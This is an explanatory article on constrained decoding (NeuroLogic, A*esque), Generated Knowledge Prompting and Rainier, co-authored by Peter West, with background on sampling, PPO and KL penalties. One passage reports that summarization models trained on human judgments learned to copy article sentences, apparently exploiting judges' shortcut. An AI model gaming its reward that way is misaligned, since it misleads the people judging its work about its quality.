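# Peter West's co-authored work on steering language models: NeuroLogic decoding, Generated Knowledge Prompting and Quark

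## Steering language models in 2020–2022 and West's part in it

Controllable generation is the problem of giving a language model's text chosen properties, such as containing certain words or avoiding insults. Between 2020 and 2022 Peter West, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, co-authored four papers on it. NeuroLogic and its successor A*esque enforce word constraints during generation. In Generated Knowledge Prompting, a model produces relevant facts before it answers a question. Quark trains a model away from toxic and repetitive text.

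The language models of this period included GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. They were much weaker than today's models, and GPT-2 had no training in following instructions. Getting such a model to mention four given words in one sensible sentence was then a research problem.

### From probabilities to text

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the text in the training data.

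The network outputs a probability for each possible next token. A separate procedure, decoding, turns these probabilities into text by picking a token, appending it to the text and running the model again.

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the choice between greedy decoding and sampling with the question "What is the capital of Australia?" A well-trained model assigns the highest probability to Canberra, but some to Melbourne, Sydney and even Darwin. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here gives the right answer. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it occasionally produces Sydney.

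Greedy decoding can still miss the most probable sentence, because the most probable first token may have only improbable continuations. Suppose one token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.3, while another token has 0.4 and a continuation with 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the 0.6 token and produces a pair with probability 0.18, although the other pair has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the *k* best-scoring partial texts at each step, so with *k* = 2 it would keep both tokens and find the better pair.

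Beam search gives no guarantee either, since there are far too many possible texts to search them all. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*, also point out that beam search ranks partial texts only by the tokens they already contain, without estimating what could follow.

The probability of a text is a rough guide to its quality in translation, where the input leaves little freedom, but a very poor one in open-ended writing. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with *k* = 32 named a Mexican university and then repeated the name over and over. Sampling from the full list of probabilities avoided the loop but produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

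They attribute the gibberish to GPT-2 spreading a little probability over tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens. Each is unlikely, but together they come up often enough to derail a passage, and each bad token becomes part of the context for every later one.

Their remedy was nucleus sampling. At each step, it keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen number *p*, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and samples from the set. With *p* = 0.9, the set has one member if "Canberra" has probability 0.92 after "The capital of Australia is", but it may have hundreds after "She went out and bought a". The older top-*k* sampling keeps the same number of tokens at every step, which is too many in the first case or too few in the second.

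Nucleus sampling became widely used because it worked, before there was a theory to explain why. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that all the remaining tokens have a nonzero true probability, meaning that each could occur at that point.

### Where predicting web text falls short

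Researchers at the time often complained in their papers that these models repeated themselves, produced abusive text and ignored instructions. These problems have rather different causes.

Repetition comes partly from the model and partly from the decoding. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, the probability of a phrase rises each time it is repeated. A decoding method that searches for probable text therefore tends to fall into a loop. Human writing, by contrast, contains improbable words throughout. Nucleus sampling removes most of the repetition without changing the model.

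Cutting off improbable tokens does much less to prevent toxicity, because insults can be among the probable ones. Web text contains plenty of abuse, and a model that fits that text well will assign abuse a fair probability. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, note that offensive completions can follow even innocuous-looking prompts.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) attribute models' failures to follow instructions to their training objective, since predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks. On a web page, "Explain photosynthesis" might be one line of an exam paper, so another exam question would be a good prediction. Scale alone doesn't fix this, because a larger model may just be better at continuing the exam paper.

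### Three places to intervene

Someone who wants different text out of a model can change the choice of tokens, the input or the weights.

Changing how tokens are chosen leaves the model itself unchanged, so no training is needed. It can enforce strict requirements, such as a word that must appear, but it takes extra computation every time the model runs and requires access to the token probabilities. Lu, West and colleagues (2020) used this approach in *NeuroLogic Decoding*, and A*esque extended it.

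Changing the input is the least demanding option, since it requires only the ability to send the model text. The added text shifts the model's probabilities but doesn't guarantee a particular output, and only experiments can show whether it shifts them far enough. *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) took this approach.

Another way to steer a language model is to change its weights by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further. Quark takes this approach. Most of the extra work happens during training, and the model can then generate text with ordinary decoding. But fine-tuning can unintentionally damage other abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 got worse at some reading-comprehension tests and at translating French, and they recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the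 training.

The division is a convenience, and several earlier methods straddle it. Four of them matter later as comparisons for Quark:

- CTRL is a model that Keskar and colleagues trained on text with a "control code" such as Reviews or Horror in front, so that a user can choose a style by putting the same code before a prompt.
- PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced, uses a small topic or sentiment model to nudge the language model's internal activations at each token, with no retraining.
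- *GeDi* (2020) uses one language model, trained to separate wanted from unwanted text, to guide the token choices of another.
- DExperts (2021) raises the scores of tokens favoured by a model fine-tuned on wanted text and lowers the scores of those favoured by a model fine-tuned on unwanted text.

### Reward functions, PPO and the KL penalty

The simplest kind of fine-tuning needs examples of good text to imitate, but judging text is often easier than collecting it. A reward function is a program or model that scores a finished text, such as a toxicity detector or a classifier of positive and negative reviews. Reinforcement learning has the language model generate texts, scores them with this function, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring texts more probable. This is difficult because the score applies to the whole text, so it is unclear which tokens were responsible for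 it.

In 2022 the standard algorithm for this was proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Applied to language, PPO alternates between sampling and updating. In the sampling phase, the current model generates a batch of texts and the reward function scores them. In the updating phase, the algorithm calculates how far each score is above or below the expected reward, then makes the choices behind better-than-expected results more probable and the others less so. The expected reward usually comes from a value function, an additional learned component that predicts the reward.

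PPO trains on the same batch several times, which saves data but can change the weights far too much. It therefore removes any incentive to move the probability of a choice by more than a set fraction from its value at sampling. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with a limit of 20 per cent and −0.39 with no limit or penalty, the latter lowered by a very poor score on one task.

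This limit applies to each round of updates, and many small rounds can still carry a model a long way from where it started. For language models that is a serious problem, because the original model is the thing that knows how to produce fluent English. The usual answer is a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the new model's token probabilities move away from the original's. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtract it from the reward:

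R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the generated text and r(x, y) is the score from the reward function. The original model gives the text probability ρ(y | x), the model being trained gives it π(y | x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. If both models give a text the same probability, the logarithm is zero and the reward is unchanged. If the model being trained makes the text a hundred times as probable as the original did, the logarithm is about 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.46 from the reward. The average of the logarithm over texts generated by the model being trained is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

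Without this kind of restraint, training produces text that scores well but reads badly. A sentiment classifier measures how positive a text is, not whether it makes sense, and Ziegler and colleagues note that optimizing one freely would lead to incoherent continuations. They also found that the further they let the model drift, the higher its reward and the less natural its samples.

The penalty can't fix a bad reward function, though. When the same team used 60,000 human judgments to train models to summarize articles, the models mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the articles. People preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The team suspected that some judges were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the training had exploited their shortcut.

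OpenAI's InstructGPT, in March 2022, made reinforcement learning from human preferences the main way to steer language models. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of other answers, and then optimized the fine-tuned model against it using PPO with a KL penalty. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

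### West and the four papers

West studied computer science at the University of British Columbia and began a doctorate under Yejin Choi at the University of Washington in 2017. West's curriculum vitae lists repeated internships between 2019 and 2023 at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, where many of the co-authors worked. West finished the doctorate in 2024, was then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, and is now an assistant professor at the University of British Columbia.

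West led none of the four papers. Ximing Lu is the first author of NeuroLogic, A*esque and Quark, and Jiacheng Liu is the first author of Generated Knowledge Prompting. West is second of six authors on NeuroLogic and third of twelve on its successor, A*esque, where a note lists West and Sean Welleck as joint second authors. West is fifth of eight authors on Generated Knowledge Prompting and sixth of eight on Quark. Only Lu, Choi and West appear on all four papers.

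Author order is a crude guide to contribution, but earlier names in this field usually mean larger contributions, which suggests that West contributed more to the two decoding papers than to the others. That fits with his being first author of *Reflective Decoding* (2021), which presents a decoding method for paraphrasing and inferring explanations that needs no labelled examples of either task. The A*esque paper won the award for best new method at NAACL 2022, a major conference on language processing.

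Early in the doctorate, West generated training data from large models and built new algorithms for smaller ones, according to a profile by UBC Computer Science. "All of a sudden, these language models could solve a lot of tasks" that researchers cared about, West recalls in the profile, and West spent the later part of the doctorate studying the limits of such models. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), with West as one of five joint first authors, examines whether models can produce expert-looking output without a matching ability to understand it.

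West now contrasts two ways of looking at language models. The popular one is engineering, where the aim is to make models do what people want. West prefers what he calls a "natural sciences lens", where the aim is to learn what models tend to do. He starts from the view that researchers still know very little about what these models contain. One open question he lists is how current alignment techniques alter or degrade a model's understanding of language.

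## NeuroLogic and A*esque decoding, which enforce word constraints as text is generated

Fine-tuning does not reliably teach a language model to use the words someone asks for. Lu and colleagues mention a GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of recipes, that still adds ingredients nobody listed. They suspect that fine-tuning mainly makes a model's text resemble the training data, which a model can do by learning what recipes sound like without getting better at sticking to the ingredients. NeuroLogic instead enforces the ingredient list during decoding.

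### Constraints as a logical formula

NeuroLogic takes its lexical constraints, the words that must or must not appear, as a logical formula. The smallest part of the formula states that a word or phrase appears in the text, or that it doesn't. Parts joined by "or" make up a clause, and the text has to satisfy every clause. Logicians call this layout conjunctive normal form. For a text that must mention food and must not mention pork, the formula is

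(food ∨ foods) ∧ ¬pork

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" has an equivalent in this form. Earlier methods typically handled only a plain list of required words.

Ideally the decoder would find the most probable text that satisfies every clause. NeuroLogic turns that strict requirement into a penalty:

ŷ = argmax over y of [ P(y | x) − λ′ · Σ (1 − Cᵢ) ]

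Here P(y | x) is the model's probability for text *y* after prompt *x*. Cᵢ is 1 if the text satisfies clause *i* and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum counts the broken clauses. The weight λ′ is large, so each broken clause carries a large penalty. There are still far too many texts to compare them all, so NeuroLogic searches for a good one with a modified beam search.

### How the search treats easy and hard words

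NeuroLogic records whether the partial text satisfies each clause and whether that can still change. A text that hasn't mentioned food yet may still do so, but one that contains "pork" can no longer satisfy a clause that forbids the word.

| State of the clause | In the example |
|---|---|
| Unsatisfied, reversible | "food" has not appeared yet |
| Satisfied, irreversible | "food" has appeared |
| Satisfied, reversible | "pork" has not appeared so far |
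| Unsatisfied, irreversible | "pork" has appeared |

If the beam holds *k* = 20 partial texts, extending each with every token in GPT-2's vocabulary produces about a million candidates at each step. NeuroLogic cuts them down to *k* by pruning, grouping and then selecting.

Pruning discards every candidate with an irreversibly unsatisfied clause, then keeps only those that rank high in both probability and the number of clauses they satisfy. The cut-offs depend on the model. In the CommonGen test described below, the probability cut-off was the top 50 candidates for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and the top 500,000 for an untuned one, presumably because an untuned model assigns the required words so little probability.

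Grouping helps keep the beam from filling with texts that contain only the easy words. Suppose the required words are "dog", "run" and "theremin". If the search simply kept the best-scoring candidates, nearly all of them would soon contain "dog" and "run", which are easy to fit in and raise the score early. Every remaining text might then be about a dog in a field, with no natural place for a theremin. NeuroLogic instead groups candidates that have irreversibly satisfied the same set of clauses, and fills the beam by taking the best from each group in turn. A text that opens with a theremin is then compared only with other texts that have used the same required words, so it can stay in the beam despite its low probability. But the number of possible groups doubles with every clause, and when there are more groups than places in the beam, the groups whose best candidates score lowest get none.

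In the selecting step, NeuroLogic ranks the candidates in each group by probability, plus a bonus for partly completing a required phrase. If the phrase is "apple tree", a text ending in "apple" gets half the bonus. When the search ends, NeuroLogic outputs the best-scoring text among those that satisfy the most clauses, so a required word can still be missing.

### CommonGen and recipes

CommonGen is a benchmark in which a model gets a few everyday concepts, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw, and must write a plausible sentence that uses them all. Coverage is the percentage of the concepts that appear in the sentence. For a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the task, NeuroLogic raised coverage from 82.2% with beam search to 97.7%. Without fine-tuning, it raised coverage from 8.3% to 96.0%.

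The second jump is less impressive than it looks. Untuned GPT-2 with beam search produces text unrelated to the concepts, so 8.3% is roughly the score for not attempting the task. The fine-tuned comparison is fairer, and there the older constrained methods had already reached 97.2% to 97.4%, but with worse text. NeuroLogic's advance was to meet the constraints without this loss of quality. On BLEU-4, which measures overlap with sentences written by people, the older methods scored 16.8 to 18.6, compared with 24.7 for beam search and 26.7 for NeuroLogic.

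Text with high coverage doesn't always make sense, though. Given "lose", "board", "balance", "fall" and "ride", the fine-tuned GPT-2 with NeuroLogic generated text about a man on a roller coaster who falls "off the board".

Recipe generation tests both required and banned words, since the text should mention every given ingredient and no others. Coverage of the given ingredients rose from 86.5% with beam search to 95.8%. Extra ingredients, as a percentage of the number given, fell from 14.3% to 0.6%. It is a little odd that any remained, because pruning should remove every ingredient on the banned list.

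### Gender bias in translation

The experiment closest to AI alignment concerns gender in translation. German and French mark gender in many job titles where English does not, and translation systems often make stereotyped errors. Lu and colleagues used English sentences, from a 2019 dataset by Stanovsky and colleagues, in which a pronoun reveals the gender of a person described by role. In the invented example "The doctor phoned the patient because she had the results", the German for "doctor" should be *Ärztin*, not the masculine *Arzt*. A separate model identifies whom the pronoun refers to, and NeuroLogic then requires the matching form of the title and bans the other one.

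In the table, accuracy is the percentage of people whose gender the translation gets right. The gap is the difference in performance between stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles, so lower is better.

| System | German accuracy | German gap | French accuracy | French gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 59.4 | 12.5 | 63.6 | 26.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | 74.1 | 30.2 | 44.7 | 29.7 |
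| Research translation model | 60.5 | 13.3 | 53.0 | 19.3 |
| The same model with NeuroLogic | 91.0 | 4.3 | 81.0 | 1.7 |
| The same, with the true gender supplied | 95.0 | 2.4 | 89.9 | 1.5 |

These improvements are large, but they are mostly due to the pronoun model, which supplies the answer that NeuroLogic then enforces. The translation model itself is as biased as before. The fix also depends on being able to list both forms of each title and determine in advance which one is right. This is feasible for German job titles but much harder for most other kinds of bias.

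### A\*esque adds an estimate of what comes next

Like beam search, NeuroLogic doesn't look ahead, so it can walk into a sentence that has no room for the words still missing. A\*esque, which Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) present in *NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding*, keeps the pruning and grouping but adds a lookahead to the score. For each candidate, the model writes a short trial continuation, five tokens long on CommonGen. The algorithm reads off how probable a missing word is at each position in that continuation and keeps the highest value. The score is then

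log P(text so far) + λ₂ · log P(a missing word appears in the lookahead)

where λ₂ sets how much the estimate counts. If several words are missing, only the most reachable one enters the score.

In the paper's example, the sentence must include "car", "drive" and "snow". The text so far is "I drive my car during the", and the model gives "summer" a probability of 0.4 and "winter" 0.2, so beam search prefers "summer". The table uses the team's weight of 0.25 and natural logarithms, and leaves out the earlier words because they are the same for both continuations. The two probabilities of reaching "snow" are invented for illustration.

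| Next word | Log of its probability | Invented chance of "snow" | 0.25 × log of that chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| summer | −0.916 | 0.001 | −1.727 | −2.64 |
| winter | −1.609 | 0.5 | −0.173 | −1.78 |

"Winter" has the higher score, but with these numbers that is true only if the weight λ₂ is above about 0.11. For translation, the team used 0.05.

A\*esque decoding is named after A\* search, a 1968 method for finding the shortest path through a network. Both methods add the score so far to an estimate of what remains. If that estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, A\* is certain to find the shortest path, partly because it can always return to an option it passed over earlier. A\*esque has no such guarantee, because its estimate covers only a few tokens and can be too high or too low, and it can't return to a candidate that has dropped out of the beam. Lu, Welleck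 and colleagues note that unlimited lookahead, in both length and number of continuations, would solve the problem exactly. In practice, looking further ahead helped only up to about five to seven tokens and then made the results worse.

On 100 CommonGen examples, human raters gave untuned GPT-2 with A\*esque an overall rating of 2.70 out of 3, compared with 2.60 for the best fine-tuned variant and 2.50 for NeuroLogic with or without fine-tuning. The lead over the best fine-tuned variant is small, and agreement between raters was only fair to moderate, so it's safer to conclude that fine-tuning was unnecessary here than that it did harm. Lookahead helped most where training data was scarce. In a table-to-sentence task with 0.1% of the training data (about five examples), coverage was 73.6% with beam search, 97.6% with NeuroLogic and 100% with A\*esque.

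The committee that gave the paper its NAACL award praised the thorough evaluation and called the work "an inspiring mixture of old and new" in NAACL's *best papers* announcement (2022).

### The cost of searching

Lu and colleagues stress that NeuroLogic has the same asymptotic runtime as beam search, which is *N* × *k* for a text of *N* tokens and a beam of size *k*, however many constraints there are. One older method doubles that runtime for every constraint, so ten constraints make it 1,024 times as long. The claim is right for calls to the language model, but it leaves out the work of checking and sorting candidates at every step.

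The later paper gives measured times for GPT-2 on CommonGen. Beam search took 0.20 seconds per sentence, NeuroLogic 2.04 and A\*esque 19.24. NeuroLogic was therefore about ten times slower than beam search, although the two have the same theoretical runtime. This is hard to reconcile with the first paper's claim of better text at "no extra computational cost". A\*esque was nearly a hundred times slower than beam search because it also generates trial continuations.

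Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, blame this computational expense for the low adoption of lookahead methods. In their tests on newer models, lookahead was 8.6 to 15.4 times as computationally expensive as greedy decoding. They had a small model draft the continuation and a large one check the whole draft in a single pass, which made decoding roughly 3 to 12 times faster than full lookahead but lost some of its benefit. With the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, full lookahead used every required concept in 93.1% of CommonGen sentences, compared with at most 81.7% for the faster method and 60.8% for greedy decoding.

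### Harm is not a list of words

A decoder can ban a word, but most harmful text is harmful because of what it means. Nakshatri and colleagues contrast "I can help with a murder" with "I do not support murder". A ban on "murder" blocks both the offer and the refusal, and it misses an offer to help that avoids the word. Lu, Welleck and colleagues acknowledge that A\*esque accepts only constraints written as logical expressions over words. They also warn that someone could use the method to force hateful keywords into a text.

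Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian (2023), in *NeuroStructural Decoding*, added grammatical constraints to NeuroLogic. "John introduced Kayla to Sarah" and "Kayla introduced Sarah to John" satisfy the same word constraints because they contain the same words. Their method parses each unfinished sentence and checks who is the subject and who is the object. On CommonGen, the language model BART satisfied 72.2% of the grammatical constraints with this method, compared with 58.2% with NeuroLogic.

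Bastan and colleagues also found that NeuroLogic can make output worse. For German-to-English translation, they generated the constraints automatically by translating the main words one at a time without context. Enforcing those words, including any that were wrong, lowered the BLEU score from 41.16 to 39.62, while grammatical constraints built from the same words raised it to 42.35.

To make responses harmless, Nakshatri and colleagues keep A\*esque's idea of choosing tokens by their likely continuation, but judge that continuation with a reward model instead of a word list. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen1.5, the share of harmless responses to provocative conversations was 91.75% under greedy decoding, 97.15% with full lookahead and up to 95.65% with the faster version. This method avoids having to define harm as a list of words, but its results depend on the quality of the reward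 model. Quark uses similar scores, but to retrain the language model.

By 2024, a much simpler alternative was to ask an instruction-tuned model to follow the constraint. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared this kind of prompting with several control methods, including a version of A\*esque that used a classifier in place of word constraints. Human raters scored the outputs from 1 to 10 for avoiding toxicity. With the model Mistral Instruct, prompting scored 7.86 and A\*esque 7.48. Prompting also did better on most other tasks. A\*esque did better at some sentence counts. For example, it produced exactly two sentences every time, compared with 92% of the time for prompting. Both methods usually failed to produce exactly five words, with success rates of 3% for A\*esque and 12% for prompting.

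### Constrained decoding today

Constrained decoding is now used mostly when a program reads the output. A program that expects a date in a certain field may crash if it gets a paragraph instead. Developers describe the fields they want in JSON Schema, a standard language for specifying data formats, and the decoder enforces that description. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, call constrained decoding the dominant technology for this purpose.

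The usual technique is masking, in which a program sets the probability of any token that can't lead to a valid result to zero before the model picks each token. This resembles NeuroLogic's pruning but doesn't seem to derive from it. Geng and colleagues cite a line of work going back to 2019, but not NeuroLogic. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) does cite NeuroLogic, alongside masking methods, as a system that builds logical constraints into the search.

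Masking can be much faster than NeuroLogic. On schemas for calling software functions, a tool called Guidance took 6.4 milliseconds per token, against 15.4 for the unconstrained model, because it fills in tokens that the schema already determines. Two other tools took about 30 milliseconds. Masking guarantees valid output only if the tool can handle the schema. On a hard set of real schemas, a small Llama model produced valid output 13% of the time on its own and 41% with Guidance, the best of the tools. Guidance also did best on most other measures, but the Guidance project released the benchmark, so the ranking deserves some caution.

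Masking has a problem similar to the "summer" one, because a mask shows whether a valid ending exists but not how probable the valid endings are. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with a format that allows 17 strings of digits, all equally probable under the model. Only one of them, 00000, starts with 0. Masking permits 0 and 1 as the first digit, and the model picks each half the time. After a 0 the rest is fixed, so 00000 comes up with probability 1/2 instead of 1/17.

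*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at a single step as log(1/α), where α is the total probability the model gives to the valid tokens. The distortion is about 0.1 if the model was already likely to follow the format (α = 0.9), and 4.6 if α is 0.01. To reduce it, the paper has the model write a free draft first and then apply the format with the draft in view, so that the valid tokens are no longer improbable. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead changes the model by generating text under the mask, scoring the complete results and training on those scores with a KL penalty.

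*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that constraints that fit the target programming language helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one. Output in a valid format can still be wrong, such as an invoice with every field in place but an incorrect total, so *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) checks that the values are correct and that the output fits the schema.

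## Generated Knowledge Prompting, in which a model writes relevant facts before answering

A language model can contain a fact and still get a question about it wrong. Generated Knowledge Prompting is meant to elicit such facts by having a model write them down before answering. It changes only the input, not the weights.

### Writing statements, then answering

The model that writes the statements gets an instruction, five hand-written examples and the new question. Each example pairs a question with a helpful statement. For "penguins have [blank] wings", the statement is "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." Liu and colleagues avoided "Penguins have two wings" because they wanted statements that set out the reasoning without stating the answer. The model continues this prompt several times with nucleus sampling, which produces varied statements.

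A second model then answers the question once on its own and once with each statement placed in front. Each time it gives every answer choice a probability, and the method picks the choice with the highest single probability:

â = argmax over a of [ max over m = 0, …, M of p(a | qₘ) ]

Here *a* is an answer choice, *M* is the number of statements, q₀ is the question alone and qₘ is the question with statement *m* in front.

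One of the paper's questions is "clams have evolved to have [blank] shells". On its own, the answering model gave "no" a probability of 0.37 and the correct answer, "two", 0.18. When the statement "Clams have a bivalve shell" was placed before the question, the probability of "two" rose to 0.89. No other statement gave any answer a higher probability, so the final answer was "two".

The same model can write the facts and answer the question. On one benchmark, GPT-3 gained 9.0 percentage points from statements it had written itself, so the method can help even without a stronger model to supply the facts.

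Generated Knowledge Prompting controls a model's output more loosely than NeuroLogic does. Unlike NeuroLogic, it aims to make answers more accurate, so it is less directly relevant to alignment than limits on harmful text are.

### Gains on four benchmarks

Liu and colleagues used GPT-3 to write 20 statements per question, or five for CommonsenseQA 2.0. The answering models were T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from Google, and two fine-tuned descendants of it called UnifiedQA and Unicorn. The team tested them on four multiple-choice benchmarks:

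- NumerSense asks for a missing number word in a sentence about everyday things.
- CommonsenseQA has questions about common situations, with five choices each.
- CommonsenseQA 2.0 has statements to judge true or false.
- QASC covers grade-school science, with eight choices per question.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the development sets. A dash means that the team reported no figure.

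| Benchmark | Answering model | Nothing added | Random sentences | Retrieved text | Generated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense | T5 | 67.5 | 68.5 | – | 78.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | T5 | 39.9 | 21.8 | – | 47.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | UnifiedQA | 85.2 | 85.4 | – | 85.3 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | Unicorn | 69.9 | 70.4 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| QASC | T5 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 76.9 | 58.3 |
| QASC | UnifiedQA | 81.8 | 82.2 | 90.1 | 84.0 |

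The gains were large for T5 without fine-tuning and much smaller for the fine-tuned models. On CommonsenseQA, UnifiedQA did no better with generated statements than with random sentences. Even so, the method set new records on NumerSense, CommonsenseQA 2.0 and QASC among systems that retrieved no text.

Whether Generated Knowledge Prompting outperforms retrieval depends on what text is available to retrieve. On the NumerSense test set, sentences from Wikipedia and a database of general facts raised accuracy only from 64.1% to 65.1%, while generated statements raised it to 72.5%. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, Google snippets beat the generated statements. The comparison on QASC is hardly fair, because the retrieved text consisted of the facts used to write the questions.

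A simpler baseline achieved about three quarters of the method's gain on QASC. T5 reached 55.8% when the added text was just GPT-3's continuation of each question, generated without examples of helpful facts. On CommonsenseQA, T5 scored higher with GPT-3's guesses at the answer (51.8%) than with GPT-3's statements (47.3%), although the statements gave better results everywhere else.

The method also needs a large model to write the statements. On NumerSense, statements from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 improved T5's accuracy by 10.5 points, and those from a 6.7-billion-parameter version improved it by 5.0. Statements from the two smallest versions gave no significant improvement.

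### When a confident statement is wrong

The formula selects the statement that makes the answering model most confident without checking whether it is true, so a false statement can be chosen. One false statement in the team's rating guidelines is "A game of chess has two outcomes", which supports the answer "two" when the right answer is "three".

Even when a statement is true, the correct answer it supports may need a higher probability than a wrong answer the model is very confident in. One CommonsenseQA 2.0 item is the false claim that part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others. Without an added statement, Unicorn gave the wrong answer, "yes", a probability of 1.00 after rounding. With "The player with the lowest score wins" in front, it gave "no" a probability of 1.00. The method chose "no" only because its probability was higher by an amount too small to show in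 two decimal places.

The random sentences cut T5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 39.9% to 21.8%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. This is probably because the rule picks whichever irrelevant sentence makes the model most confident in an answer.

For the error analysis, two experts rated statements that had changed T5's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong, up to 50 each from NumerSense and QASC. They judged 83% of the statements factually correct, 72% helpful and 13% harmful, where "harmful" means contradicting the right answer or supporting a wrong one. The experts' agreement was moderate.

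The experts rated 93% of the statements that corrected the model as helpful. Of the statements that misled it, they rated 39% as harmful and 21% as helpful, and 86% of the harmful ones were false. Liu and colleagues conclude that making statements more factual is a promising way to make them more helpful. That is probably right, but the benefit may be limited, because only about a third of the misleading statements (86% of 39%) were both harmful and false. In most of the other cases, T5 dropped a correct answer because of a statement that the experts considered neutral or even helpful.

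### Rainier trains a small model to write the statements

In *Rainier*, Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) tried to get useful statements from a much smaller model. West was not an author, but Jiacheng Liu, Lu and Choi were. Like Quark, Rainier changes a model's weights, but only those of the model that writes the statements, not the one that answers.

Rainier has 0.77 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate statements from a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, and then trained with PPO on this reward:

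r = ½ · [ tanh(margin with the statement) − tanh(margin without it) ]

The margin is the answering model's score for the right answer minus its score for the best wrong one, so it is positive when the model answers correctly. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A statement that moves the margin from −2 to 2 gets a reward of 0.96, and one that moves it from 2 to −2 gets −0.96. A KL penalty keeps the model that writes the statements close to the version produced by the imitation stage.

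Rainier needed both training stages, imitation and reinforcement learning, for its best results. Average accuracy on five benchmarks seen in training was 55.1% with no statements, 57.0% after imitation alone and 60.4% after both stages. Reinforcement learning alone gave 53.7%, which was worse than using no statements. Statements from GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger than Rainier, gave 59.5%, slightly below Rainier's best result.

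That advantage did not extend to four benchmarks that Rainier had not trained on. Rainier's statements raised average accuracy on these from 39.6% to 41.5%, while GPT-3's raised it to 45.0%. The paper's claim of "larger and more consistent gains" than GPT-3 therefore holds only for the benchmarks used in training.

Rainier's reward depends on whether a statement helps the answering model, not on whether the statement is true. Human raters found 64% of its statements correct and 25% incorrect, and judged 24% harmful. In the sample they rated, 420 statements had changed a wrong answer to a right one, and 246 had done the reverse. The statements also helped answering models that were not used in training, which is good evidence that Rainier had not simply learned to exploit one model's quirks.

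### Chain-of-thought prompting

Three months after Generated Knowledge Prompting, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), describing a technique that became far better known. They put worked solutions into the prompt so that the model would write out its own steps before answering. In one example, someone has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The solution starts with the five balls, works out that the two cans hold six, and adds them to get 11.

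Generated Knowledge Prompting and chain-of-thought prompting look alike but seem to have developed separately. Wei and colleagues don't cite Generated Knowledge Prompting, and they contrast their work with methods that add to a model's input. Each step in a chain of thought builds on the last and leads to the answer within a single output, whereas the statements in Generated Knowledge Prompting are independent of one another and the final answer rests on at most one of them.

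The two methods also helped with different problems. Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but did little for CommonsenseQA. To test whether the written steps merely help a model access what it knows, Wei and colleagues had it write the reasoning after the answer. The benefit disappeared, so recalling relevant knowledge was not enough, at least for maths.

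### Recalling facts in today's reasoning models

Generated Knowledge Prompting is still treated as a distinct technique. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) lists it among standard ways to write prompts, and *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) tests model-written commonsense statements with newer models. But developers have used reinforcement learning to train many current models to write at length before answering, and these reasoning models often write out related facts without a special prompt.

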